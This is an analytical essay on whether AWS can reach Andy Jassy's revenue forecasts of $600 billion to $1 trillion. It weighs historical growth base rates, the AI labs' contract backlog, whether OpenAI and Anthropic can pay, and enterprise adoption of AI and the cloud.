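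These reasons closely follow what Jassy told investors on the July call, so Futurum's agreement adds industry analysts' judgement but little new evidence. Mueller's argument that companies will rent AI computing because they can't predict their needs is more independent, since it rests on how customers buy rather than on Amazon's account of demand.

Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported that Amazon's second-quarter revenue and operating profit were higher than analysts had predicted, and concluded that AWS's faster growth had strengthened the investment case for the cloud business. They also noted that the cost of this growth was increasing, with capex rising sharply. In the third quarter, AWS's sales were 1.3% above analysts' expectations, according to 鲍.

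## The case for doubt

People who doubt Jassy's forecast often conflate three claims: that the revenue will never come, that it will come but yield too little profit, and that it will go to AWS's competitors. Jassy forecast only revenue, so AWS could reach $600 billion on time and still be a poor investment. His forecast would be wrong only if customers spend less on cloud computing than he expects or buy it from competitors instead.

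Five weeks before Jassy spoke to staff, Morgan Stanley investment researchers Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) raised all three doubts about the AI industry in general in *Bayes and Base Rates*, though they did not assess AWS. They judged that OpenAI and Oracle's cloud business each had a low probability of meeting its five-year revenue forecast. They also thought it unclear how competitors would divide the market and whether they would earn an attractive return.

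They pointed out that growth creates value only when the return on an investment exceeds the cost of capital, which is roughly what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose Amazon spent $100 billion on data centres and earned $6 billion a year from them after all costs, while its investors could get 9% elsewhere. AWS's sales would rise, but shareholders would be worse off. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the financial adviser Ameriprise, raised a related worry in February when he called negative cash flow on the scale of Amazon's plans a major red flag.

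Recent results give some support to the worry about competitors. Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud are smaller than AWS but growing faster, as Jadeja noted in *Amazon Is Winning the AI Race in the Cloud* (2026). The main evidence against the revenue forecast is the history of other large companies.

### How often large companies grow this fast

Jassy's argument relies on details of AWS's business, such as its customers, contracts and chips. Psychologists call this the inside view. Forecasters who take the outside view start by ignoring those details and looking at how often similar companies have achieved the same thing, a frequency known as the base rate. Forecasters who use only the inside view tend to be too optimistic.

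*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) covers sales growth at the world's 1,000 most valuable listed companies in each year from 1950 to 2015. It includes 1,099 ten-year records for companies that started with more than $50 billion in sales. Sales grew by 10% to 15% a year in 33 of those records and by 15% to 20% a year in ten. Sales did not grow faster than that in any record, and the median growth rate was 1.1% a year.

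These rates exclude inflation, whereas Jassy's figures presumably include it. If inflation averages 2.5%, the 16.6% annual growth that AWS needed as of March becomes 13.8% after inflation. The table adjusts each of Jassy's figures in the same way and counts the records that show growth at least as fast. Most counts are ranges because the book groups growth rates into bands of five percentage points.

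| Forecast | Yearly growth needed | After 2.5% inflation | Records at least as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300bn in 2035, from 2025 sales | 8.8% | 6.1% | 43 to 232 of 1,099 (4–21%) |
| $600bn in 2035, from 2025 sales | 16.6% | 13.8% | 10 to 43 of 1,099 (1–4%) |
| $600bn in 2036, from 2026 sales | 13.0% | 10.3% | 10 to 43 of 1,099 (1–4%) |
| $1tn in 2036, from 2026 sales | 19.0% | 16.1% | 0 to 10 of 1,099 (under 1%) |
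| $1tn in 2031, from 2026 sales | 41.5% | 38.1% | none of 1,810 five-year records |

The third row is now the fairest test of the March forecast because it includes AWS's rapid growth in 2026. The required rate is just above 10% after inflation, so the true count is probably close to 43, or about one record in 25.

Even that may overstate AWS's chances, because the sample leaves out companies that did not survive the full ten years. Larger companies also tend to grow more slowly. The smallest averaged 12.6% a year over ten years, against 0.8% for those with sales above $50 billion. AWS's 2025 sales were about twice that threshold after adjusting for inflation, and Mauboussin and colleagues published no ten-year table for companies above $100 billion.

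However, the 1,099 records come from far fewer companies, because a company's decades starting in 1990 and 1991 count separately even though they share nine years. Many of the largest companies of that period sold oil, cars or financial services, and few had a new market growing as quickly as AI. AWS is also a division of a much larger company, whose cash it can draw on. Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledged the same mismatch when they compared Oracle's cloud division with whole companies.

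Fast growth usually fades too. According to McKinsey's *The ten rules of growth*, only a third of the fastest-growing 25% of companies between 2009 and 2014 kept up their pace for the next five years. Mauboussin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between a company's growth in one year and the next. In their method, a forecaster starts from the typical growth rate for a company's size and moves 30% of the way towards its latest rate.

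That method gives about 9% growth for AWS in 2026, including inflation, based on its 20% growth in 2025. AWS is on course for 37%. The method doesn't account for signed contracts, which gave Jassy much better information about the coming year. It gives about 14% for 2027, which could easily be wrong again because customers have already reserved most of that year's capacity.

Those reservations apply much less to the 2030s. After two years of 40% growth, AWS would need to grow 7% a year from 2028 to reach $600 billion. That is about 4.5% after inflation, and only about a quarter of the large companies' ten-year records showed growth that fast. A quarter probably understates AWS's chances, because its growth would be likely to slow over several years and not all at once. Still, AWS could meet the two-year projection and miss the March forecast.

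Base-rate judgements can also become outdated quickly. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI forecast $145 billion of revenue in 2029, which required growth of 108% a year from 2024. Mauboussin and Callahan found no such five-year growth in almost 18,900 records of US companies that started at a similar size. But FutureSearch, a forecasting company, now estimates that OpenAI's run rate will be $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026. From there, OpenAI would need to grow by just under 40% a year to meet its 2029 forecast. That is still very fast, but it has precedents. Mauboussin and Callahan had recommended updating the odds in this way, and named early sales growth as one result that should raise them.

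### Amazon as a counterexample

Amazon itself has beaten these odds. It reported sales of $107.0 billion for 2015 (Amazon, 2016) and $716.9 billion for 2025. Sales therefore grew 21% a year, or roughly 17% after inflation, a rate that at most ten of the 1,099 earlier records matched.

So a business of about AWS's size can grow fast enough to reach $600 billion in ten years. But a single success can't show how often that happens, particularly when people pick it because it succeeded and overlook companies that had $100 billion of sales in 2015 and about the same in 2025.

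Mauboussin and colleagues warn that executives often base a forecast on one remembered case, which tends to make it too optimistic. They describe an experiment in which Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer asked private equity investors to estimate the return on a current deal and then to recall two similar past deals. The investors expected almost 30% from the current deal, but the past deals had returned close to 20%. More than 80% of the investors who had estimated a higher return for the current deal lowered their estimates when given the chance.

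Amazon's own record deserves more weight than a randomly chosen company's because AWS shares Amazon's management and money. That record is a reason to put AWS's chances above one in 25, but it isn't enough to estimate how far above. AWS has fewer markets to rely on than Amazon as a whole, which could make up for slow growth in one market with fast growth in another. Amazon's sales rose by $610 billion over the decade, and AWS can account for at most about a fifth of that. The rest came from stores, advertising, subscriptions and other businesses.

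### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to surge. Traffic grew enormously, but the companies had laid far more cable than it required, and better equipment kept increasing how much data each strand could carry. Prices collapsed, and in 2002 WorldCom and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy. Mauboussin and Callahan cite the boom as a precedent for the AI build-out, and note that companies are investing more in AI than their predecessors did in railways or the internet.

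The telecoms companies were right that people would use the internet far more. They lost money because they built too much too soon, and much of the benefit went to businesses such as Amazon that used the cheap capacity. The precedent therefore gives more reason to doubt AWS's profits than to doubt demand for AI.

Amazon answers that customers are already using what it builds, whereas much of the telecoms cable lay idle for years. This difference makes a glut in 2026 very unlikely.

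But shortages also lead industries to overbuild. Herrera reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will together spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. Each can see how much demand it is turning away, but some customers may be asking several suppliers for the same capacity. Data centres take about two years to build, so the companies could keep adding capacity after the shortage ended. AWS's long contracts would protect part of its revenue, but customers on metered pricing could leave or demand lower prices straight away.

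AI servers also lose value much faster than cable. The investors who bought bankrupt companies' fibre could wait years for traffic to catch up, but a server with a five-year life would lose a fifth of that life in one idle year. Amazon is better protected than the telecoms companies were in other ways, because it can delay buying servers and has profits from other businesses. A glut would be more likely to cut its prices and margins than to threaten its survival.

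Large projects often disappoint even without a glut. Mauboussin and Callahan cite Bent Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 projects, of which 8.5% met both budget and deadline, and only 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. Data centres should do better, because companies increasingly build them from repeated modules, and modular projects tend to succeed more often than one-off designs.

### If AI work gets cheaper

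AWS's revenue depends on the price of computing as well as the amount it sells, and better chips keep lowering the cost of a given AI task. In February, Amazon said that Trainium4 would perform six times as many calculations as Trainium3 in FP4, a compact number format used in AI. A customer with a fixed amount of work could then rent far fewer chips.

Suppose the price of AI work fell by 30% a year. For its AI revenue to grow by 16.6% a year, a fairly ordinary rate, AWS would have to sell 67% more work every year, and about 165 times as much after ten years. If the price halved every year, AWS would have to sell nearly 4,800 times as much after ten years. Both rates of price decline are illustrations.

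After a 30% price cut, customers must buy at least 43% more for revenue to stay level. The usual reply is that cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's total coal use.

So far, use seems to have grown by much more than that. If all customers' spending on Bedrock rose nearly sevenfold, as it did among Fortune 500 companies, while tokens rose nearly 17-fold, then revenue per token fell by about 60%. The estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups of customers, and better models also attracted more use.

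AWS's revenue also won't necessarily fall as fast as the price of AI work, because AWS rents out servers by the hour and can charge more for a server that does more. Its costs can rise too. Jassy said more expensive memory chips were the main reason for raising the 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Over ten years, the outcome will depend on whether customers keep finding uses for AI that were previously too expensive, since a company that wants software to check every invoice gains nothing from checking each one 100 times.

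### How Amazon's shares moved

Amazon's shares fell for nine trading days in a row up to 13 February, their longest losing streak since 2006. They lost 18%, or about $463 billion in market value, and the Taipei Times (2026) traced much of the drop to the $200 billion spending plan. Amazon announced that plan after the market closed on 5 February, so the first three falls came before the announcement.

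Amazon's shares closed up 1.63% on 17 March, the day Jassy told staff about the possible doubling, and barely moved in after-hours trading, according to Stocktwits' *Amazon Expects AWS Sales To Be $600B By 2036*. Some or all of the gain may have come before Reuters published the remark.

Sapariya and colleagues wrote that the shares "rallied sharply" after the July results, even though Amazon had raised its spending plan to $220 billion and analysts had expected $206 billion. The shares fell again after the October results, from a close of $243.79 on 29 October to 6.7% below that before the market opened the next day, according to Jadeja.

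Other news came out at the same time as Jassy's forecasts, so these moves may not show that investors were indifferent to $600 billion and disliked $1 trillion. In October, Amazon's advertising sales and its profit forecast for the holiday quarter also disappointed investors, and Alphabet's shares had plunged that day after its own results. The July results included AWS's fastest growth in more than four years and $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

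Share prices also depend on profit across the whole company and on what investors already expected. If investors had expected AWS to reach $700 billion, news that pointed to $600 billion could lower the price, even though it supported the March forecast. Investors responded differently to higher spending in February and July, which suggests they were judging whether AWS's latest growth justified the cost. Their reactions are therefore weak evidence about AWS's sales in 2036.

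### Jassy's interest in the forecast

Jassy is responsible for the $220 billion, and a much larger AWS is the main justification for spending it. Many of the staff who heard his March remark also had money at stake, since Amazon recorded $19.5 billion in stock-based pay in 2025.

Large forecasts can also influence competitors. Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that AI companies may announce grand plans partly to discourage others from building, which the strategy scholar Michael Porter called a preemptive strategy. They were discussing the industry's many infrastructure deals, and there is no evidence that Jassy had this aim. In *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses*, Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, urges OpenAI to stop giving investors long-range revenue forecasts.

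Jassy's forecast could still be right. He can see contracts and customer requests that outsiders can't, and AWS has grown more than twice as fast in 2026 as his March figure required. But executives can be overconfident without meaning to mislead anyone. Mauboussin and colleagues cite research in which finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain stock market returns. The returns fell within those ranges only a third of the time.

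In February 2015, Elon Musk hoped that Tesla would grow by 50% a year for a decade from sales of about $6 billion. No company of that size had ever done so. At that rate, Tesla's annual sales would have reached about $346 billion, but they were below $100 billion in 2025. Tesla still grew faster than almost every company that had started at its size. AWS could likewise grow exceptionally fast for a decade and still fall far short of $1 trillion.

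## Whether demand depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

AWS's backlog of signed contracts nearly tripled in a year, from $200 billion in September 2025 to $578 billion in September 2026. About two-thirds of the increase came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jassy cites such contracts as evidence that customers want what Amazon is building. Sceptics doubt that two young AI labs, which Amazon helps to fund, can keep paying for it. But the labs account for a much smaller share of AWS's current sales than of its backlog.

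### What a cloud contract promises

A large customer usually promises to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount. It rarely pays in advance. AWS bills the customer for what it uses, and the minimum matters only if the customer spends less than that.

MZ (2026), a writer who spent most of nine years at Microsoft selling its Azure cloud and still owns Microsoft shares, describes how sales teams worked out how much a customer would commit to spend. They listed the customer's planned projects, such as closing one data centre in the second year and moving an accounting system in the third, and added up the computing each would need. Every plan MZ saw started small and rose steeply. Larger commitments earned deeper discounts, so customers signed for as much as their boards would approve. If a customer fell short, Microsoft could bill it for the difference, but in practice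 both sides used the shortfall as a bargaining point in the next contract.

The written terms of Anthropic's contract with Amazon are strict. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that they include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it had used only $90 billion of a $110 billion minimum when the contract ended, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion. Anthropic can't cancel unless Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

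The revenue also depends on Amazon, which earns it only as it delivers capacity, so a late data centre delays sales even if the customer is eager to pay. Customers have paid very little of the money in advance. MZ found that Amazon held $24.9 billion of customers' prepayments in June 2026, including Prime memberships. Even if all of it had come from AWS customers, it would have covered only 5% of the backlog at the time.

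Amazon's quarterly filings also give the average remaining life of these contracts, weighted by value. It stayed at about four years in 2024 and 2025, then rose to 5.5 years in March 2026 and 6.4 in June. By September it had fallen to 6.1 years, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026).

MZ calculated that the backlog AWS added in the year to June had an average life of nearly eight years. A ten-year contract used evenly would have an average life of five years, so MZ concluded that the new customers must plan to spend most of the money near the end of their contracts. For ten-year contracts, the calculation implies that use will grow by about 61% a year, with only about half a percent of the total coming in the first year.

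That conclusion assumes Amazon measures the average time until it delivers each dollar of backlog. If Amazon instead measures how long each contract has left to run, a new ten-year contract counts as ten years, however the customer spreads its spending. The reported figures fit this simpler reading well. In March, AWS had $364 billion of backlog with an average life of 5.5 years. Adding Anthropic's $110 billion, with almost ten years to run, gives an average of about 6.5 years, close to the 6.4 that Amazon reported in June.

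Under MZ's pattern, Anthropic would also pay AWS less than $600 million in the first year of its contract. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the third quarter. MZ warned against treating 61% as a precise estimate of Anthropic's plans. The labs' spending will probably still rise over time, because AWS has yet to build much of the capacity. But the average life doesn't show how steeply it will rise.

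### The contracts and when AWS counted them

OpenAI signed a $38 billion, seven-year contract with AWS in November 2025. It added another $100 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which made up more than 80% of that quarter's increase in AWS's backlog, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*.

In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years. The agreement covers Graviton and Trainium2 through Trainium4 chips, with an option to buy later ones. The prospectus Anthropic published in October for a planned public share sale gives a firmer figure of at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036.

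Amazon's first-quarter backlog left out the Anthropic contract, according to Belcourt, a machine-written summary of the April earnings call. The dates support this, since the quarter ended in March and Anthropic signed in April. MZ found that by June, Amazon's note on the backlog mentioned both labs' contracts.

| End of | Backlog | Increase | Average remaining life | Lab contract first included |
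|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $200bn | – | about 4 years | – |
| December 2025 | $244bn | $44bn | about 4 years | OpenAI, $38bn |
| March 2026 | $364bn | $120bn | 5.5 years | OpenAI, a further $100bn |
| June 2026 | $496bn | $132bn | 6.4 years | Anthropic, $110bn |
| September 2026 | $578bn | $82bn | 6.1 years | none known |

The labs therefore account for more than 80% of the increase in each of the three quarters to June 2026. In the third quarter, however, other customers with shorter contracts probably signed for most of the $82 billion. Anthropic's minimum comes entirely from its April agreement, and OpenAI is not known to have signed another large contract with AWS, though it could have done so without announcing it. The average remaining contract life also fell. If the new business had consisted of eight- or ten-year contracts, the average would have stayed at about 6.4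 years or risen, even allowing for three months of ageing.

### Estimates of the labs' share of the backlog

The highest estimate in circulation, about half, comes from the same report by The Information, published in May 2026. It counted Anthropic's April contract as well as Amazon's backlog at the end of March. OpenAI's $138 billion and Anthropic's $100 billion would then make up $238 billion of $464 billion, or 51%. (The "half of $2 trillion" in Parekh's title covers four cloud providers together.)

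People also cite a much lower figure of 16% for OpenAI alone. Its source is unclear, but it matches OpenAI's first $38 billion as a share of the $244 billion backlog at the end of 2025. If it was calculated that way, it was out of date within three months. In November 2026, Sean calculated that Anthropic's minimum was about 19% of the latest backlog.

On the latest figures, OpenAI's $138 billion is about 24% of the $578 billion, which brings the two labs' combined share to about 43%. This is the best available estimate, but it could be slightly too high because the labs have already used some of what they signed for. It would be too low if OpenAI had added to its contract since March.

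Without OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, AWS would still have a backlog of about $330 billion, 65% more than its entire backlog a year earlier. So demand from other customers is also growing quickly, although more slowly than the total backlog.

Amazon's chip business depends more heavily on the labs. Belcourt puts customers' Trainium commitments at more than $225 billion as of April. OpenAI and Anthropic had just signed for more than $200 billion between them, much of it for Trainium, so they probably account for most of those commitments. If the labs cut back, Amazon would have much more trouble finding new users for Trainium than for its ordinary computing.

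### What the labs pay AWS now

Anthropic's contractual minimum averages $11 billion a year, about 6% of AWS's $184 billion run rate. Anthropic could be using more than that or, early in the contract, less.

OpenAI probably accounts for little of the demand for AWS so far. It planned to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2025, but The Information expected much of that to go to Microsoft. Its Trainium capacity starts only in 2027. If OpenAI spreads its $138 billion in AWS spending over about eight years, it will pay an average of $17 billion a year.

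Amazon does not publish what Anthropic pays it, but the amount can't exceed Anthropic's total computing bill, which was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 21% of AWS's $45.98 billion in sales that quarter. Anthropic's actual share was lower because it also buys computing from Google, Microsoft and others.

Estimating Anthropic's contribution to AWS's growth also requires its 2025 spending. The Information reported that Anthropic had expected to spend more than $20 billion on servers in 2026, about triple its 2025 total, which implies that it spent roughly $1.7 billion in an average quarter of 2025. The table assumes that AWS received the same share of Anthropic's server spending in both years.

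| AWS's share of Anthropic's computing bill | Payments to AWS, Q3 2026 | Share of AWS's sales | Share of AWS's growth over the year | AWS's growth without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $2.5bn | 5% | 16% | 34% |
| Half | $4.9bn | 11% | 32% | 28% |
| Three-quarters | $7.4bn | 16% | 47% | 22% |

Amazon's contract makes up 28% of the $389.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to its four largest cloud suppliers. If Anthropic now divides its spending similarly, the first row is the closest estimate, and Anthropic accounts for about a twentieth of AWS's sales but nearly a sixth of its growth.

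AWS would have grown by at least a fifth without Anthropic in all three rows. To reach $600 billion by 2036, it needs to grow only 13% a year from 2026, so the March forecast does not require Anthropic to keep expanding at its present pace. AWS grew by 39.3% with Anthropic's help. To grow by more than 40% in 2027 and 2028, it will probably need both OpenAI and Anthropic to use much more capacity.

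AWS also relies on Anthropic as a supplier. Amazon said in April that more than 100,000 customers run Anthropic's Claude models on AWS. AWS keeps part of what they pay. At the end of 2025, Anthropic expected cloud companies to keep nearly $2 billion from reselling its models in 2026 and $6 billion in 2027, according to The Information. The table leaves out these sales. AWS might not lose all of them if Anthropic ran into trouble, because Bedrock customers could switch to another company's model.

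Growth at Anthropic won't necessarily bring AWS more business either. The lab is building its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct, to replace expensive short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft make up only about 31% of its total spending commitments. Anthropic could grow far larger and still buy little more from AWS than its contract requires.

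### Amazon's money in both labs

Herrera reported from the prospectus that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to another $15 billion. The latest round began with the April cloud contract, when Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*.

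Critics call this circular financing, because Amazon can get some of its own money back as revenue. Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on AWS. Amazon records its stake in the lab as an asset, so the purchase does not reduce operating profit. AWS records $5 billion of sales and, at its current margin, about $1.9 billion of operating profit. Amazon looks larger and more profitable, although no outside customer has paid it anything.

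The lab's order then helps justify more data centres. With more computing power, the lab can build better models, and investors may value it more highly, which would raise the value of Amazon's stake. In April, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at about $74 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion, according to Fortune (2026). By June, Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion.

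Each of these steps can also reverse. If a lab's customers cut their spending, the lab might spend less on AWS just as investors lowered its valuation. Amazon would lose sales and take a loss on its stake, while still owning the data centres it had built for the lab.

Amazon's later investment payments to Anthropic depend on milestones measured in computing capacity, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, though the published documents black out the amounts. The same documents cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12%.

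But Amazon's investments are too small to pay for the contracts. If Amazon invests everything it has promised, it will have put $83 billion into the two labs, about a third of the $248 billion they have committed to AWS. Even if the labs spent all of that money on AWS, they would need another $165 billion from elsewhere. Amazon's money could cover a larger share of the payments in the early years. The $18 billion it has already invested in Anthropic would cover about 20 months of Anthropic's average minimum payments.

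Other suppliers are financing Anthropic too. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, and the chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (a form of debt) instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent would become about $1.56 billion of debt after five years. Such arrangements let Anthropic expand before it has the cash, but leave it with larger bills later.

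Anthropic's sales are the best evidence against the objection that demand is circular. The lab had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. For demand to be fully circular, nearly all of this money would have to come from the labs' backers, which is very unlikely with such a broad customer base.

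Anthropic also still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so customer payments must have covered most of its bills. Amazon's investment may have made Anthropic more willing to choose AWS, but Anthropic could have paid AWS so far without that money.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its minimum commitment to Amazon is $110 billion, or 12% of that total. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

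Anthropic might avoid part of the bill. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion of it comes from agreements that Anthropic or its suppliers may be able to end, or that still depend on conditions. That leaves about $682 billion, and the Amazon minimum is among the firmer commitments.

Anthropic looks able to make its payments over the next year. It must pay about $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, slightly more than its revenue for the year would be if sales stayed at their third-quarter level. But at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice the payments due.

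The years after that depend on growth. Anthropic expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. In the third quarter, it spent about 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. To keep that share the same, it would need revenue to average about $180 billion a year over the period, about 2.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

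Anthropic could get there quickly. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, and three more quarters at that rate would more than triple it. But growth had already slowed from 144% in the previous quarter, and the company expects it to slow further. Its computing bill rose by 77% in the third quarter, much faster than its revenue.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It would have made an operating profit without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. It also spent $5.0 billion on computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. A more lasting concern is that discounts and price cuts on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

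The main weakness is that Anthropic has committed to its suppliers for much longer than its customers have committed to it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed future business, roughly $1 for every $83 it has since reported owing under its own contracts.

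AWS's backlog therefore looks more secure than the demand that supports it. A bank that uses Claude by the hour may have promised Anthropic nothing beyond this month, but its spending helps Anthropic meet a commitment to AWS that runs to 2036. To make its revenue more secure, Anthropic is offering discounts to companies that sign for several years. Until many more do, Anthropic will depend largely on sales it must renew each month to meet its AWS commitment.

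### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI is harder to assess, because the available figures are mostly estimates and projections. FutureSearch estimates that its run rate will be $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026. Paying AWS an average of $17 billion a year would use about a quarter of that, before OpenAI paid Microsoft, Oracle or anyone else.

OpenAI's total commitments are far larger. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average, though OpenAI has since changed some of its contracts. Early in 2026, the company projected spending about $180 billion on servers in 2029 alone, according to The Information. That is nearly three times its current run rate and more than the $145 billion of revenue it had forecast for that year in autumn 2025.

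OpenAI has since become more ambitious about revenue as well. The Information reported that the labs' spending projections assumed their revenue in 2029 would be 20 to 30 times what it was in 2025. If OpenAI fell short of that, it might still meet its AWS commitment by cutting other spending first or raising more money. But it has promised similar payments to several suppliers, and they would all be competing for the same cash.

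Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, raised this concern about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished in February. OpenAI is legally committed, Thill said, "but they actually have to do well to pay the bill." The same is true of its AWS contract, and OpenAI appears less able than Anthropic to cover a bad year from its own sales.

### If a lab needs less than it signed for

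MZ thinks renegotiation is more likely than default. A lab that could not use all its capacity might ask for more time, a lower minimum or different chips. Amazon would have reasons to agree, because it owns part of both labs and sells their models, so it would gain little by forcing either into bankruptcy. Extending a ten-year contract to fifteen years could preserve the full backlog while cutting average annual sales by a third.

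AWS could also rent the capacity to somebody else, and might even get a better price while customers are competing for every chip. But OpenAI's two gigawatts of Trainium and Anthropic's five total nearly twice the power capacity that AWS added in 2025. AWS could probably find a use for the machines if one lab lost customers to the other. If both labs cut back because businesses wanted less AI than expected, AWS would have to rent out their capacity while its other AI customers were also cutting back.

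## Whether ordinary companies will follow the AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised to spend at least $28 billion a year on AWS on average, which is less than 5% of $600 billion. Even if both labs spend several times that minimum, most of the $600 billion would have to come from other customers. Jassy expects those customers to add AI to the software that runs their businesses and to move more of that software off their own servers.

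### The barbell

According to VectorShift, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked Jassy in February how the top-heavy AI market was changing. Jassy compared demand to a barbell, with weight at both ends and much less in between. One end is the AI labs and a few hugely popular applications, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. The other is companies that use AI to cut costs or work faster, for example by automating customer service or catching fraud.

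Jassy calls the middle group "enterprise production workloads", meaning the everyday software that takes bookings, processes insurance claims or runs a shop's website. Some of it already uses AI throughout, but most does not. He also includes new businesses built around AI in this group.

An insurer that gives its staff a chatbot for drafting letters belongs at the cost-saving end. If it rebuilds its claims system so that a model reads every photograph and repair estimate, it belongs in the middle, and whoever runs the model earns money on every claim. Removing the model would mean rebuilding the system again. That helps explain why Jassy said in February that the middle "very well may end up being the largest and the most durable" part, as CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* (2026) reported.

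By July Jassy was more confident about the size of demand from ordinary companies, telling investors that in his opinion it "will be the largest absolute segment". But he said he did not know whether it would grow as steeply as the AI labs' demand had. According to Tunguz (2026), the $1 trillion estimate depends on how quickly ordinary companies' demand arrives.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth from ordinary companies than from AI labs. A lab with new funding can use more computing as soon as a supplier has it available, but an insurer first has to connect a model to old records, find out how often it makes mistakes and decide who is responsible for them. In 2025 Jassy said customers were "struggling with deploying agents into production in a secure and scalable way", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sees Agentic AI Customers Shaping Future Growth*. A year later he was still describing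 the same problem, saying that the work of giving an agent memory, an identity, access to tools and some way for people to monitor it had "stalled many production deployments".

AWS sells ready-made parts for building AI agents in a service called AgentCore. Tens of thousands of customers now use it, and in the third quarter of 2026 they deployed twice as many agents as in the previous three quarters combined, Millward reported. Amazon is also investing $1 billion in a team of engineers who build AI systems with customers. Companies are getting past the trial stage, but many still seem to need a lot of help.

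Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, has found that heavily regulated companies in healthcare, finance, insurance and manufacturing are adopting AI fastest, according to Gerut (2026) in *Amazon’s Andy Jassy sees a $1 trillion cloud*. Wood says regulation had already forced them to put their data in order, so adding AI required relatively little further spending.

### The move from companies' own servers

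Jassy's other source of growth is the shift of IT spending from on-premises systems to the cloud, which does not depend on AI, although AI may speed it up. By his estimate, 85% of that spending is now on-premises, and Fortune (2026) quoted him in July as saying he expected the balance to "flip in the next 10 to 20 years". He repeated the 85% figure in October.

Jassy has said for years that only a small share of IT spending is in the cloud. Around 2019, the Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper, reported from one of his keynotes that 96% of IT spending was on-premises and 3% was in the cloud. In late 2020, SiliconANGLE's *How Amazon's cloud chief aims to reset the competitive landscape*, based on an interview with Jassy, also put the on-premises share at 96% of nearly $4 trillion in annual spending. In 2021, Jassy put the cloud's share at less than 5%, according to the trade publication Cloud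 Wars.

Jassy did not explain on the July call where the 85% comes from. Outsiders usually calculate such a share by dividing cloud sales by estimated total IT spending and treating the rest as on-premises. SiliconANGLE (2020) did this and put the cloud at 4% to 6%. The research firm Gartner (2019) estimated public cloud revenue at $227.8 billion for 2019, which is 6% of the $3.8 trillion it projected for total IT spending that year. Jassy's later figure of less than 5% is lower, so he was probably counting less as cloud or more as IT.

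AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud products had combined sales of $126.3 billion in the second quarter, according to figures Tunguz collected from company accounts. That is about $505 billion a year, or 13% of the $4 trillion spent on IT in 2020. Including smaller cloud companies would raise the share, while accounting for growth in IT spending since 2020 would lower it, so the 2026 figure of about 15% is believable. But some of those sales went to AI labs, whose spending raises the cloud's share even if no other company moves any computing off its own servers.

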